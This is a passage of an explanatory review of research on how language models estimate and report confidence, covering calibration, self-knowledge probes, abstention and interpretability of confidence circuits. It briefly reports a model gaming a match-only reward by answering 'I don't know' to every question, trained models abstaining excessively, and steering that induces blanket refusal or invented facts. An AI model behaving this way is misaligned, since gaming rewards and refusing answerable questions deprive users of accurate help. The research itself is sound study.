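An answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the squared error of the model's confidence (the Brier score for a single answer). At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer scores 0.9975 and a wrong one scores −0.9025.

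To see which confidence earns the most, suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by writing the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. If "David Fincher" has a 0.84 probability of being right, the model earns 0.71 on average by stating a confidence of 0.84, 0.69 by stating 0.95, and 0.68 by stating 1. The term $p^2$ also rises with $p$, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right.

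Dropping the point for a right answer would remove that second incentive. A model could then avoid any penalty by giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of zero, whereas "David Fincher" with an honest 0.84 would bring an average penalty of 0.13. Some proper scoring rules also cannot replace the Brier score. If the point were kept but the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with an even chance of being right would score −0.19 on average, and a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of zero would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works when the penalty has a suitable upper limit. The Brier score has one, but the logarithmic penalty can grow without limit.

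The proof identifies the best possible strategy, but training may not reach it. The strategy also does not require a detailed estimate for each question. Once the model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, and $p$ represents the uncertainty that remains given the model's information. A model that could not distinguish the questions in a group would score highest by writing the group's success rate after each one.

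In the experiment, the model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence in the answer. The table compares this training with the alternatives, first on the kind of question the models had trained on and then as an average over six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
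|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the ECE on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained with the reward had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a model trained only to be right and then told to analyse its uncertainty.

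The separate classifier in the third row is a second network that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether an answer was right, given the question and the written solution. On familiar questions it did almost as well as the model rating itself, so the model's good self-ratings there may use only information that another network could get from the same text. The model's advantage was larger on the other question sets. But when the training questions came from mathematics, the classifier was better than the model at separating right and wrong maths answers (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67).

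An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high in absolute terms, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the method, keeping the same form of reward and also using the confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

### Where the measures disagree

After Damani and colleagues trained a model on right answers alone, its stated confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The average output probability of the tokens in its answers was about as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC was 0.72, the highest in the comparison. A user would have found more of the model's mistakes by reading its output probabilities than by asking how confident it was. This advantage did not hold everywhere, since the AUROC of the output probabilities was only 0.52 on mathematics. Output probabilities are usually too high after step-by-step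 reasoning, because the model has already settled on an answer by the time it writes it out.

A model's stated confidences can also contradict one another, because it can rate two incompatible answers as likely. This can't happen with consistency, since the shares of samples naming Fincher, Tarantino and Coppola always add up to 1. Damani and colleagues collected a model's different answers to the same question, averaged the confidence it stated for each answer, and added up the averages. The total was close to 1 on familiar questions but often above 1 on unfamiliar ones, even after calibration training.

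Consistency fails most seriously on errors that the model repeats. If the model names Tarantino in all ten samples, the consistency of the answer is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, just as they would be if it had named Fincher ten times. More samples would not help, and the output probability of "Quentin Tarantino" would also be high. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) explains this failure by dividing total uncertainty about the meaning of an answer into two parts. Semantic entropy captures the uncertainty that remains if we assume a single model's probabilities are correct. The other part is uncertainty about which model is correct, and it is very hard to estimate for large networks.

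Models may repeat errors on questions about misconceptions, since they can learn the same falsehood from many texts. Tian and colleagues found that the ECE of agreement among samples was between 0.07 and 0.15 on trivia for all five models, but between 0.41 and 0.45 on TruthfulQA. Frequent agreement on wrong answers is the most likely explanation, though the figures do not show that each wrong answer recurred. Asking GPT-3.5 to judge its own answers hardly helped, as its P(True), also estimated from samples, had an ECE of 0.47. Stated confidence was somewhat better calibrated than agreement in four of the five models, and in those four it was also more useful for choosing which answers to keep.

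Cacioli's experiment gives an idea of how common the problem could be. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B. It was right all ten times on 48.2% of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. He did not report how often the ten wrong answers were the same. Among questions where all ten answers agreed, the share answered correctly could therefore be anywhere from 57%, if the ten wrong answers were always the same, to 100%, if they never were.

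Cacioli's measure of what he calls self-consistency counts how many of the ten samples are correct. It requires the answer key, so it can't be computed from the samples' agreement alone. The AUROC of 0.999 he reports for it therefore only seems to contradict the findings above.

The answer key is useful in training, however. Cacioli trained the model to write a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His planned version failed because it used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so it contained almost no examples of low confidence. In an unplanned second attempt he included the other questions, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774. The model now wrote 5% after about half of its answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% after nearly all the rest, of which 77% were right.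 Its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training also changed its answers.

Cacioli trained a control model on the same confidences in shuffled order, and it stayed at chance. The model with the correct targets must therefore have learned to distinguish questions it tends to get wrong from those it tends to get right, even without seeing whether its samples agree. It may have learned something about its own knowledge, or only which trivia questions are obscure.

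## Predicting what it knows and declining to answer

Most of the measures described so far rate a particular answer, either the model's own or one a researcher proposes. People can also judge whether they know something before they try to answer, and that judgement can differ from their rating of the answer they then give. In the *Fight Club* example, the model names Fincher in about 83% of random draws but occasionally names Sofia Coppola. A good judge should rate "Sofia Coppola" as almost certainly false. Before any answer exists, a good prediction should be about 83%, because it concerns the question rather than one reply. A model that could make such predictions would have a basis for declining to answer.

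### Training a model to predict its own success

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained base models to make this prediction, which they called P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1 and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was two thirds. They gave each model an extra output, separate from its token predictions, that turned its activations at the end of the question into a probability. They then trained the whole network to make that probability match the labels.

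The training target was a success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, an AI researcher, a model is asked for any composite number from 1 to 100. If it picks a number in that range at random, it will be right about three quarters of the time, so its correct P(IK) is about 0.75 even if it does not know what a composite number is.

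The table shows how well the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted its own success. One version trained only on trivia, and the other on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and short programs. Neither version trained on the school maths problems in the last row.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
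|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated. On other tasks they were mostly too low, even where they ranked the questions well. On arithmetic, for example, the version trained only on trivia had a Brier score more than four times that of the version also trained on arithmetic. On story completion it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Training on four tasks fixed this for those tasks. On the school maths problems, which were still new to it, the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

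P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the models had trained on questions alone. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%. Articles generally raised P(IK) on trivia questions, short ones more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article. On maths problems, P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

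The question about the rodeo hall of fame was the same both times, so these results can't be explained by a fixed difficulty rating that the model had learned for each question. But the model may have been judging how easily anyone could answer from the text in the prompt. That judgement needs no information about the model itself, and only a separate test could show whether another model would make it equally well. The 78% also reflects what the model read as well as what it remembered, so it shows that the model expected to find the answer in the article without showing that it already knew the answer.

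### What a model learns from its own successes

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what kind of signal this training produces. They used ten small models from Alibaba, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral whose weights anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning first, so the researchers could read two quantities directly from the output probabilities.

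The first was the model's accuracy on a question, meaning the probability it gave to the correct option. The second was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of their probabilities. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if a single option has all the probability. Yax and colleagues call it output consistency. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its concentration is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

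Yax and colleagues trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering. They added a small set of trainable weights to the network and a linear probe on its final activations. They used about 90% of the questions for training and tested the models on questions from separate categories. In medicine, for example, the models trained on anatomy, surgery and other fields, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions. The modified networks could no longer answer questions, so each one predicted the accuracy of the original model rather than its own.

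Before training, the researchers asked the models to write down their chance of being right. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had improved for every model on every set of questions. The two correlations are not fully comparable, because the first comes from written percentages and the second from a probe.

On new medical topics, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high on questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On new arithmetic problems, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

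Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training problems included multiplication by larger numbers as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. The academic and medical tests covered topics different from those in training. Predictions also followed concentration when models trained on arithmetic faced academic or medical questions. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the more the predictions followed concentration rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

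The models also learned the two signals at different times. On academic and medical questions, predictions followed concentration early in training. Later, the predictions matched the models' accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but the match did not carry over to the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare the models at this later stage to an outside observer who uses examples to learn where the model does well.

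The activations at the end of the network directly determine the output probabilities, so learning to predict concentration from them might be uninteresting. To check this, Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close tracking of accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared, but the predictions on academic and medical questions followed concentration as much as before. The middle of the network therefore already contains information about how concentrated the answer will be.

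### Why confident errors escape detection

A simple calculation shows why training would lead a model to rely on concentration. Suppose that on an unfamiliar topic it can detect that 97% of the probability will go to one of four options, but not whether that option is correct. Suppose also that such strongly favoured options are right 80% of the time. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is then

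$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.78$$

The model should predict 0.78 for all these questions, including those on which its accuracy is 0.01. A prediction below 0.25 would make sense only if the favoured option were right less than a quarter of the time, so concentration alone never justifies such a low prediction as long as the model does better than chance.

A model that declined to answer whenever its prediction was low would therefore avoid many of its hesitant errors but few of its confident ones. Sampling many answers has the same weakness. Yax and colleagues suggest that some confident errors may be undetectable from the inside, because a model can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a truth. They cite Caziot and Mamassian (2021), who similarly found that people's confidence in perceptual judgements reflected the consistency of their answers more than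 their accuracy. Models' stated confidence may follow the same pattern. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) let models opt out of answering and found that their stated confidence matched their willingness to commit to an answer more closely than it matched the answer's correctness.

Yax and colleagues tested small models at reduced numerical precision on recall questions, so their study does not show that confident errors are undetectable in every model. A model that reasons before it answers might detect that its most probable option conflicts with something else it has learned.

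### Asking whether the model knows

Researchers can also ask a model whether it knows something. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) put each trivia question to a model twice. They asked for the answer in one conversation and asked whether the model knew the answer, yes or no, in another. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not base its yes or no on the answer it gave.

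The obvious score is the share of questions on which the reply matched the result, with "yes" counting as a match for a right answer and "no" for a wrong one. But a model that gets 90% of the questions right would score 90% just by always saying yes. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell signals from noise. In this theory, answering the question is the type 1 task, and telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones is the type 2 task. The measure is type 2 d′ ("d-prime"):

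$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model outputs "yes" for questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it outputs "yes" for questions it gets wrong. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model with equal hit and false alarm rates scores 0, whatever those rates are. Park and colleagues call a score of around 1 moderate and treat 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

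The table gives results for three commercial models from late 2025 and for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before and after special training. The two columns of "yes" rates are calculated from other percentages that Park and colleagues report.

| | Accuracy | Replies that matched the result | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
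| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 35.7% | 62.7% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51.2% | 69.6% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of matching replies but the lowest d′ of the commercial models, because it claimed to know the answers to 88% of the questions it got wrong. All three commercial models would have had more matches if they had always said yes. Their replies still carried some information, since each model said yes more often to questions it got right than to those it got wrong. But the "no" replies were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 82% of the questions it had claimed not to know, and GPT-5.2 54%.

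Type 2 d′ corrects for a general tendency to say yes only if the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width. Otherwise, a model's score can change just because the model becomes more cautious. Park and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC from the output probabilities of "yes" and "no". For the small Qwen2.5 models, the special training raised the AUROC from 0.60–0.68 to about 0.75, so the improvement did not depend on that assumption.

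For this training, Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model, tested each on both prompts, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best copies. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another for a reply that matched the result. The first point was needed because, when they rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made "no" the correct reply every time.

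The trained Qwen2.5 reached a higher d′ than the commercial models, although it knew far fewer answers. It might only have learned which questions sound familiar, so Park and colleagues ran another test with invented facts. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then gave it the special training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 before the special training to 0.65 after it. Because the events were fictional, the model could not have relied on familiarity with the topics from pretraining. But it might have recognised the questions it had just studied without checking whether it could recall the answers.

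### Knowing and declining are separate skills

The trained models also became better at declining to answer. Park and colleagues added an instruction, not used in training, to say "I don't know" where appropriate. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 then chose correctly between answering and declining on 78% of questions, compared with 60% before that training.

Training a model directly to decline does not reliably have the reverse effect. Park and colleagues applied an existing method of this kind, R-Tuning, to a Qwen2.5 base model. The model improved from 15% to 93% on the method's own measure of abstention, but its type 2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning that it now claimed to know the answer slightly more often when it was going to be wrong than when it was going to be right. Its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 21%. A method for calibrating confidence reduced the ECE of the three-billion-parameter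 model from 73% to 2% but raised its d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41.

The outcome seems to depend on the training and on what researchers measure afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes a game in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had to answer a question or delegate it. Training on the game also brought the model's stated confidence closer to the uncertainty across its answer options, although the only training labels were "answer" and "delegate". As in the work of Yax and colleagues, stated confidence became a better guide to how decided the model was, which is different from whether it was right.

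### Familiar names and refusals

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the mechanism behind such refusals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

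They then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a small number of directions, many of which correspond to something a person can identify. Some directions became active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, an "unknown" direction became active on the invented song "Turquoise Submarine", and its "known" counterpart on the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". The same directions distinguished known from unknown players, films, cities and songs, most clearly in the middle layers of the network.

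To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They asked the post-trained version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse to answer almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

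The interventions were strong, at about twice the normal size of the activations, so the comparison with random directions of the same strength is important for showing how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in general. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested. The unknown-name direction also interfered with the part of the network that retrieves facts about a name, so it seems to affect both recall and the decision to refuse.

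Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch them off. The results for Gemma fit this account only in part. In Gemma, refusal depended mostly on an active signal that a name is unfamiliar, and adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly.

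Either arrangement can fail, because recognising a name is different from knowing the fact in question. The Anthropic researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers. People make a similar mistake when they feel they know an answer because the words in the question are familiar.

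### Why models guess

Even a model that can tell fairly well when it doesn't know something may have learned to answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would produce some errors even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that later training and evaluation reward guessing. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three answered, and none gave the right title or year.

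Under ordinary grading, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. The average score for answering is

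$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. With a probability of 0.84, "David Fincher" would score 0.36 points on average, so the model should answer. At 0.63 the average score would be 2.52 − 3 = −0.48, so the model should decline. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, the average score for answering is positive only when the probability is above $k/(1+k)$. Graders can therefore choose any threshold by setting the penalty, such as 1 point for a threshold of 50% or 9 points for 90%.

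The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 60 questions that both models would get right 95% of the time and 40 harder ones that both would get right 20% of the time. The first model answers everything, and the second declines the 40 hard questions. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the first earns 57 + 8 = 65 points on average and the second earns 57. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first averages 48 − 88 = −40 points and the second averages 48. Developers who select models without the penalty will prefer the one that guesses, even if the other is just as good at recognising the hard questions.

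To do well under the second rule, a model must also place its confidence on the right side of the threshold. Forecaster B from the earlier example gave 0.99 to its seven right answers and 0.90 to its three wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.75, it would answer all ten questions and score 7 − 9 = −2, while Forecaster A, which gave 0.70 every time, would decline them all and score 0. Yet B's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, so with a threshold of 0.95 it would answer only the seven it gets right and score 7.

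A model that answers when it should have said "I don't know" may still contain information that its answer was likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found directions for known and unknown names using sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, before post-training taught it to decline questions. In other cases the information may be missing, as it may be for the confident errors that Yax and colleagues describe. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look for this information inside the model and then, as Kumaran and colleagues do, test whether the model uses it when deciding whether to answer.

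## How confidence is computed and whether it guides behaviour

Neuroscientists who study decisions explain confidence in two ways, and researchers have begun to apply both to language models. Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. On a first-order account, the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence, so the more strongly it favours "left", the surer the person is of that answer. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, based on signals that partly overlap with the evidence behind the choice.

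*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction, which comes from Fleming and Daw (2017), to stated confidence. If stated confidence is first-order, the "95%" after "David Fincher" is read from the output probabilities that produced the name. If it is second-order, the network evaluates how well the answer fits the question, and the result can differ from those probabilities.

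The two accounts make different predictions about errors. People who press the wrong button often realise it at once. A purely first-order system could not do this, because the evidence that led it to the wrong answer would also make it confident in that answer.

Random sampling complicates the prediction for language models. If an unlucky draw makes the model write "Sofia Coppola", a first-order readout would still be low, because the output probability of "Sofia" was only about 4%. If the model then rejects the answer, that is not evidence of a separate evaluation. A better test is a wrong answer that the model strongly favours. A first-order readout has to be high for that answer, whereas a separate evaluation could be low, or could also be high because of its own biases. People, for example, tend to become more confident in an option just because they chose it.

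### Following confidence through a network

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced how Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained Google model, computes the confidence it states. They first collected its answers to trivia questions. Then they showed it each question and answer again, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt "Confidence:". They took the model's next words as its stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 over 7,858 questions.

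Gemma has 62 layers. At every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, the token's activation. Attention can add information from earlier tokens to this activation, but never from later ones. The line break after the answer is a useful place to look because the network has by then processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the network evaluates answers only on request, nothing stored at the line break should control the rating. If it evaluates them as it goes along, the evaluation may already be stored there, where attention can retrieve it at the final colon.

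The researchers intervened at the line break in several ways. They began with activation steering. They took 25 questions on which Gemma had been almost certain and 25 on which it had given its answer no chance, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{r}_{\text{high}} - \bar{r}_{\text{low}}$$

They then added a multiple of $v$ to the activation $r$ on new questions, giving $r + \alpha v$. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so $v$ does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding $v$ at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but only in layers around 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

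Any account would predict the colon result, because the network produces its rating from that position. The line-break result is more informative, but steering shows only that changing the activation there changes the rating, not that the rating normally depends on it.

Activation patching comes closer to showing this. The researchers chose only questions on which confidence was normally high, then replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which removed the information about what the answer was. Confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. So the line break alone holds enough information to restore part of the rating.

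In the opposite test, called noising, they left the answer intact and replaced only the activation at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident cases. This partly disrupted the ratings, but the same replacement at the next token had no effect.

But the line break might store the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it. To check this, the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. When they replaced the activation from a question Gemma had rated high with one from a question it had rated low, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activation mostly transferred confidence rather than the content of the other answer.

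Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often the digit changed.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10% | none |
| Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | none |
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
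| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |

The line break therefore collects information from the answer in the middle layers, and the final colon retrieves it some layers later. Kumaran and colleagues call this cached retrieval.

Information about the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. In the full prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions follow the answer. When the researchers prevented every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed, and 40% still changed when only the line break could attend to it. Much of the missing information must normally travel through the instructions, so the network may do part of the evaluation after it has read the request for it. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

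The experiments also do not quite show that the model evaluates its answers unprompted. The prompt begins by telling the model that it will see a question and its earlier answer, and a model that has seen many grading tasks might infer from this that an evaluation is coming. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a network computes the same activations whether it writes an answer or reads it, but this is true only if all the preceding text is the same. When Gemma originally wrote these answers, its prompt began with the confidence instructions.

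Patching the line break also restored confidence in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a model from Mistral that reasons step by step before answering. But on multiple-choice questions, the swaps had no statistically significant effect. In Magistral, noising the line break made no difference, apparently because the reasoning text contained the same information. The researchers did not test whether small changes in the prompt's wording matter.

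### More than output probabilities

These interventions show where the confidence is, but not what it is based on. To find out whether it merely summarises the output probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in stated confidence each source could predict. They summarised the log probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then calculated how much the activations added:

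$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

On questions it was not fitted to, a linear model using all six summaries predicted 10% of the variance in stated confidence ($R^2 = 0.10$). Adding the layer-40 activation at the line break raised this by 38 percentage points. That increase may be an underestimate, because in a separate analysis a differently tuned probe predicted about 75% of the variance from the line break alone.

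The researchers also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the network selects the answer's first token. If stated confidence were read from the signal used to select that token, steering there should have changed it. But steering, patching and noising at the colon all had no effect on stated confidence.

Gemma's stated confidence is therefore not a simple readout of token probabilities, which rules out the most direct first-order account. A subtler first-order account is still possible, in which a network has an internal signal for how strongly it favours Fincher, however it words the answer, and both the answer and the rating depend on that signal. The six summaries would miss much of this signal because they describe only one string of words. A harder test for the second-order account would compare the activations with consistency across samples, which groups answers by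 meaning.

The additional information did not make the ratings more accurate overall, either. The average log probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.71 for stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe the ratings as reflecting a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That may be right, but some of the 38 points could come from something less useful, such as a tendency to give high ratings on certain topics.

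The study also doesn't directly test the prediction about confident errors. The researchers cite their own later work, which suggests that the same post-answer activation plays a role in detecting errors. The activation controls the rating, but that doesn't establish how often the rating is low when the model strongly favours a wrong answer.

### Circuits that inflate confidence

Zhao and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a model is wrong but states high confidence. They used the badly calibrated three-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. For each question a model got wrong, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the right answer. They then compared how strongly the network favoured high confidence figures over low ones:

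$$L = \text{average logit of } \{70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99\} - \text{average logit of } \{0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30\}$$

To find the cause of overconfidence, they examined cases where replacing the model's answer with the right one sharply lowered $L$. For example, a model that had wrongly named Quentin Tarantino as the director of *Fight Club* would be sure of Tarantino and doubtful about David Fincher, the actual director.

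They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to $L$ and selected the 3,000 most important, fewer than 0.6% of the connections in either model. In tests on two sets of questions, removing these connections eliminated between 74% and 79% of the preference for high figures. The components that further tests identified as most important were mostly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same across sets of questions. In Qwen2.5, eight of the top ten components for one set of factual questions were also in the top ten for both of the others.

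Steering these components while the models rated their answers improved calibration. On the PopQA question set, expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. The improvement was smaller on multiple-choice questions, about 33% and 57%.

A steered model can have a low ECE without being able to recognise its mistakes. At the steering setting with the lowest ECE, Llama's Brier score was 0.161. A model that got 20% of the questions right and wrote "20%" after every answer would have about the same Brier score, 0.16, and an ECE of 0. Slightly weaker steering gave Llama a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). This suggests that the stronger steering removed some useful information along with the overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that too much steering interferes with other parts of the confidence computation.

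They interpret the circuit as a default towards high confidence that does not depend much on the facts. In a further test, the circuit responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct. It also overlapped only partly with the circuit the model used to retrieve facts, which ran through earlier layers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) also examines the separation between signals of accuracy and stated confidence.

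This is compatible with the results for Gemma. A network could evaluate its answer at the line break and still add a bias before it writes the rating, much as a bathroom scale can respond to weight and always read five kilos too high. Zhao and colleagues measured the components' contributions at the last token of the prompt, which is where Kumaran and colleagues found that the network turns its evaluation into a rating. Zhao and colleagues also searched specifically among confident errors, so they were likely to find whatever makes confidence insensitive to the truth. Their circuit explains why confidence is too high in those cases, but it doesn't explain everything that determines confidence. The two studies are also hard to compare because Gemma 3 27B is about nine times larger than the other model.

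On either account, a stated confidence has identifiable causes inside the network. That gives some support to premise 2 of the argument from self-evaluation to belief, which requires an internal state that represents how likely the model is to be right. Interventions at the line break change the rating, so such a state would be more than an artifact of the probe. It is less clear whether it represents the chance of being right or something looser, such as how plausible an answer sounds.

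### Using confidence to decline

Premise 3 requires a state that guides behaviour other than what the model says about its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects the decision to answer. They gave four post-trained models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options each, and ran the experiment in four phases.

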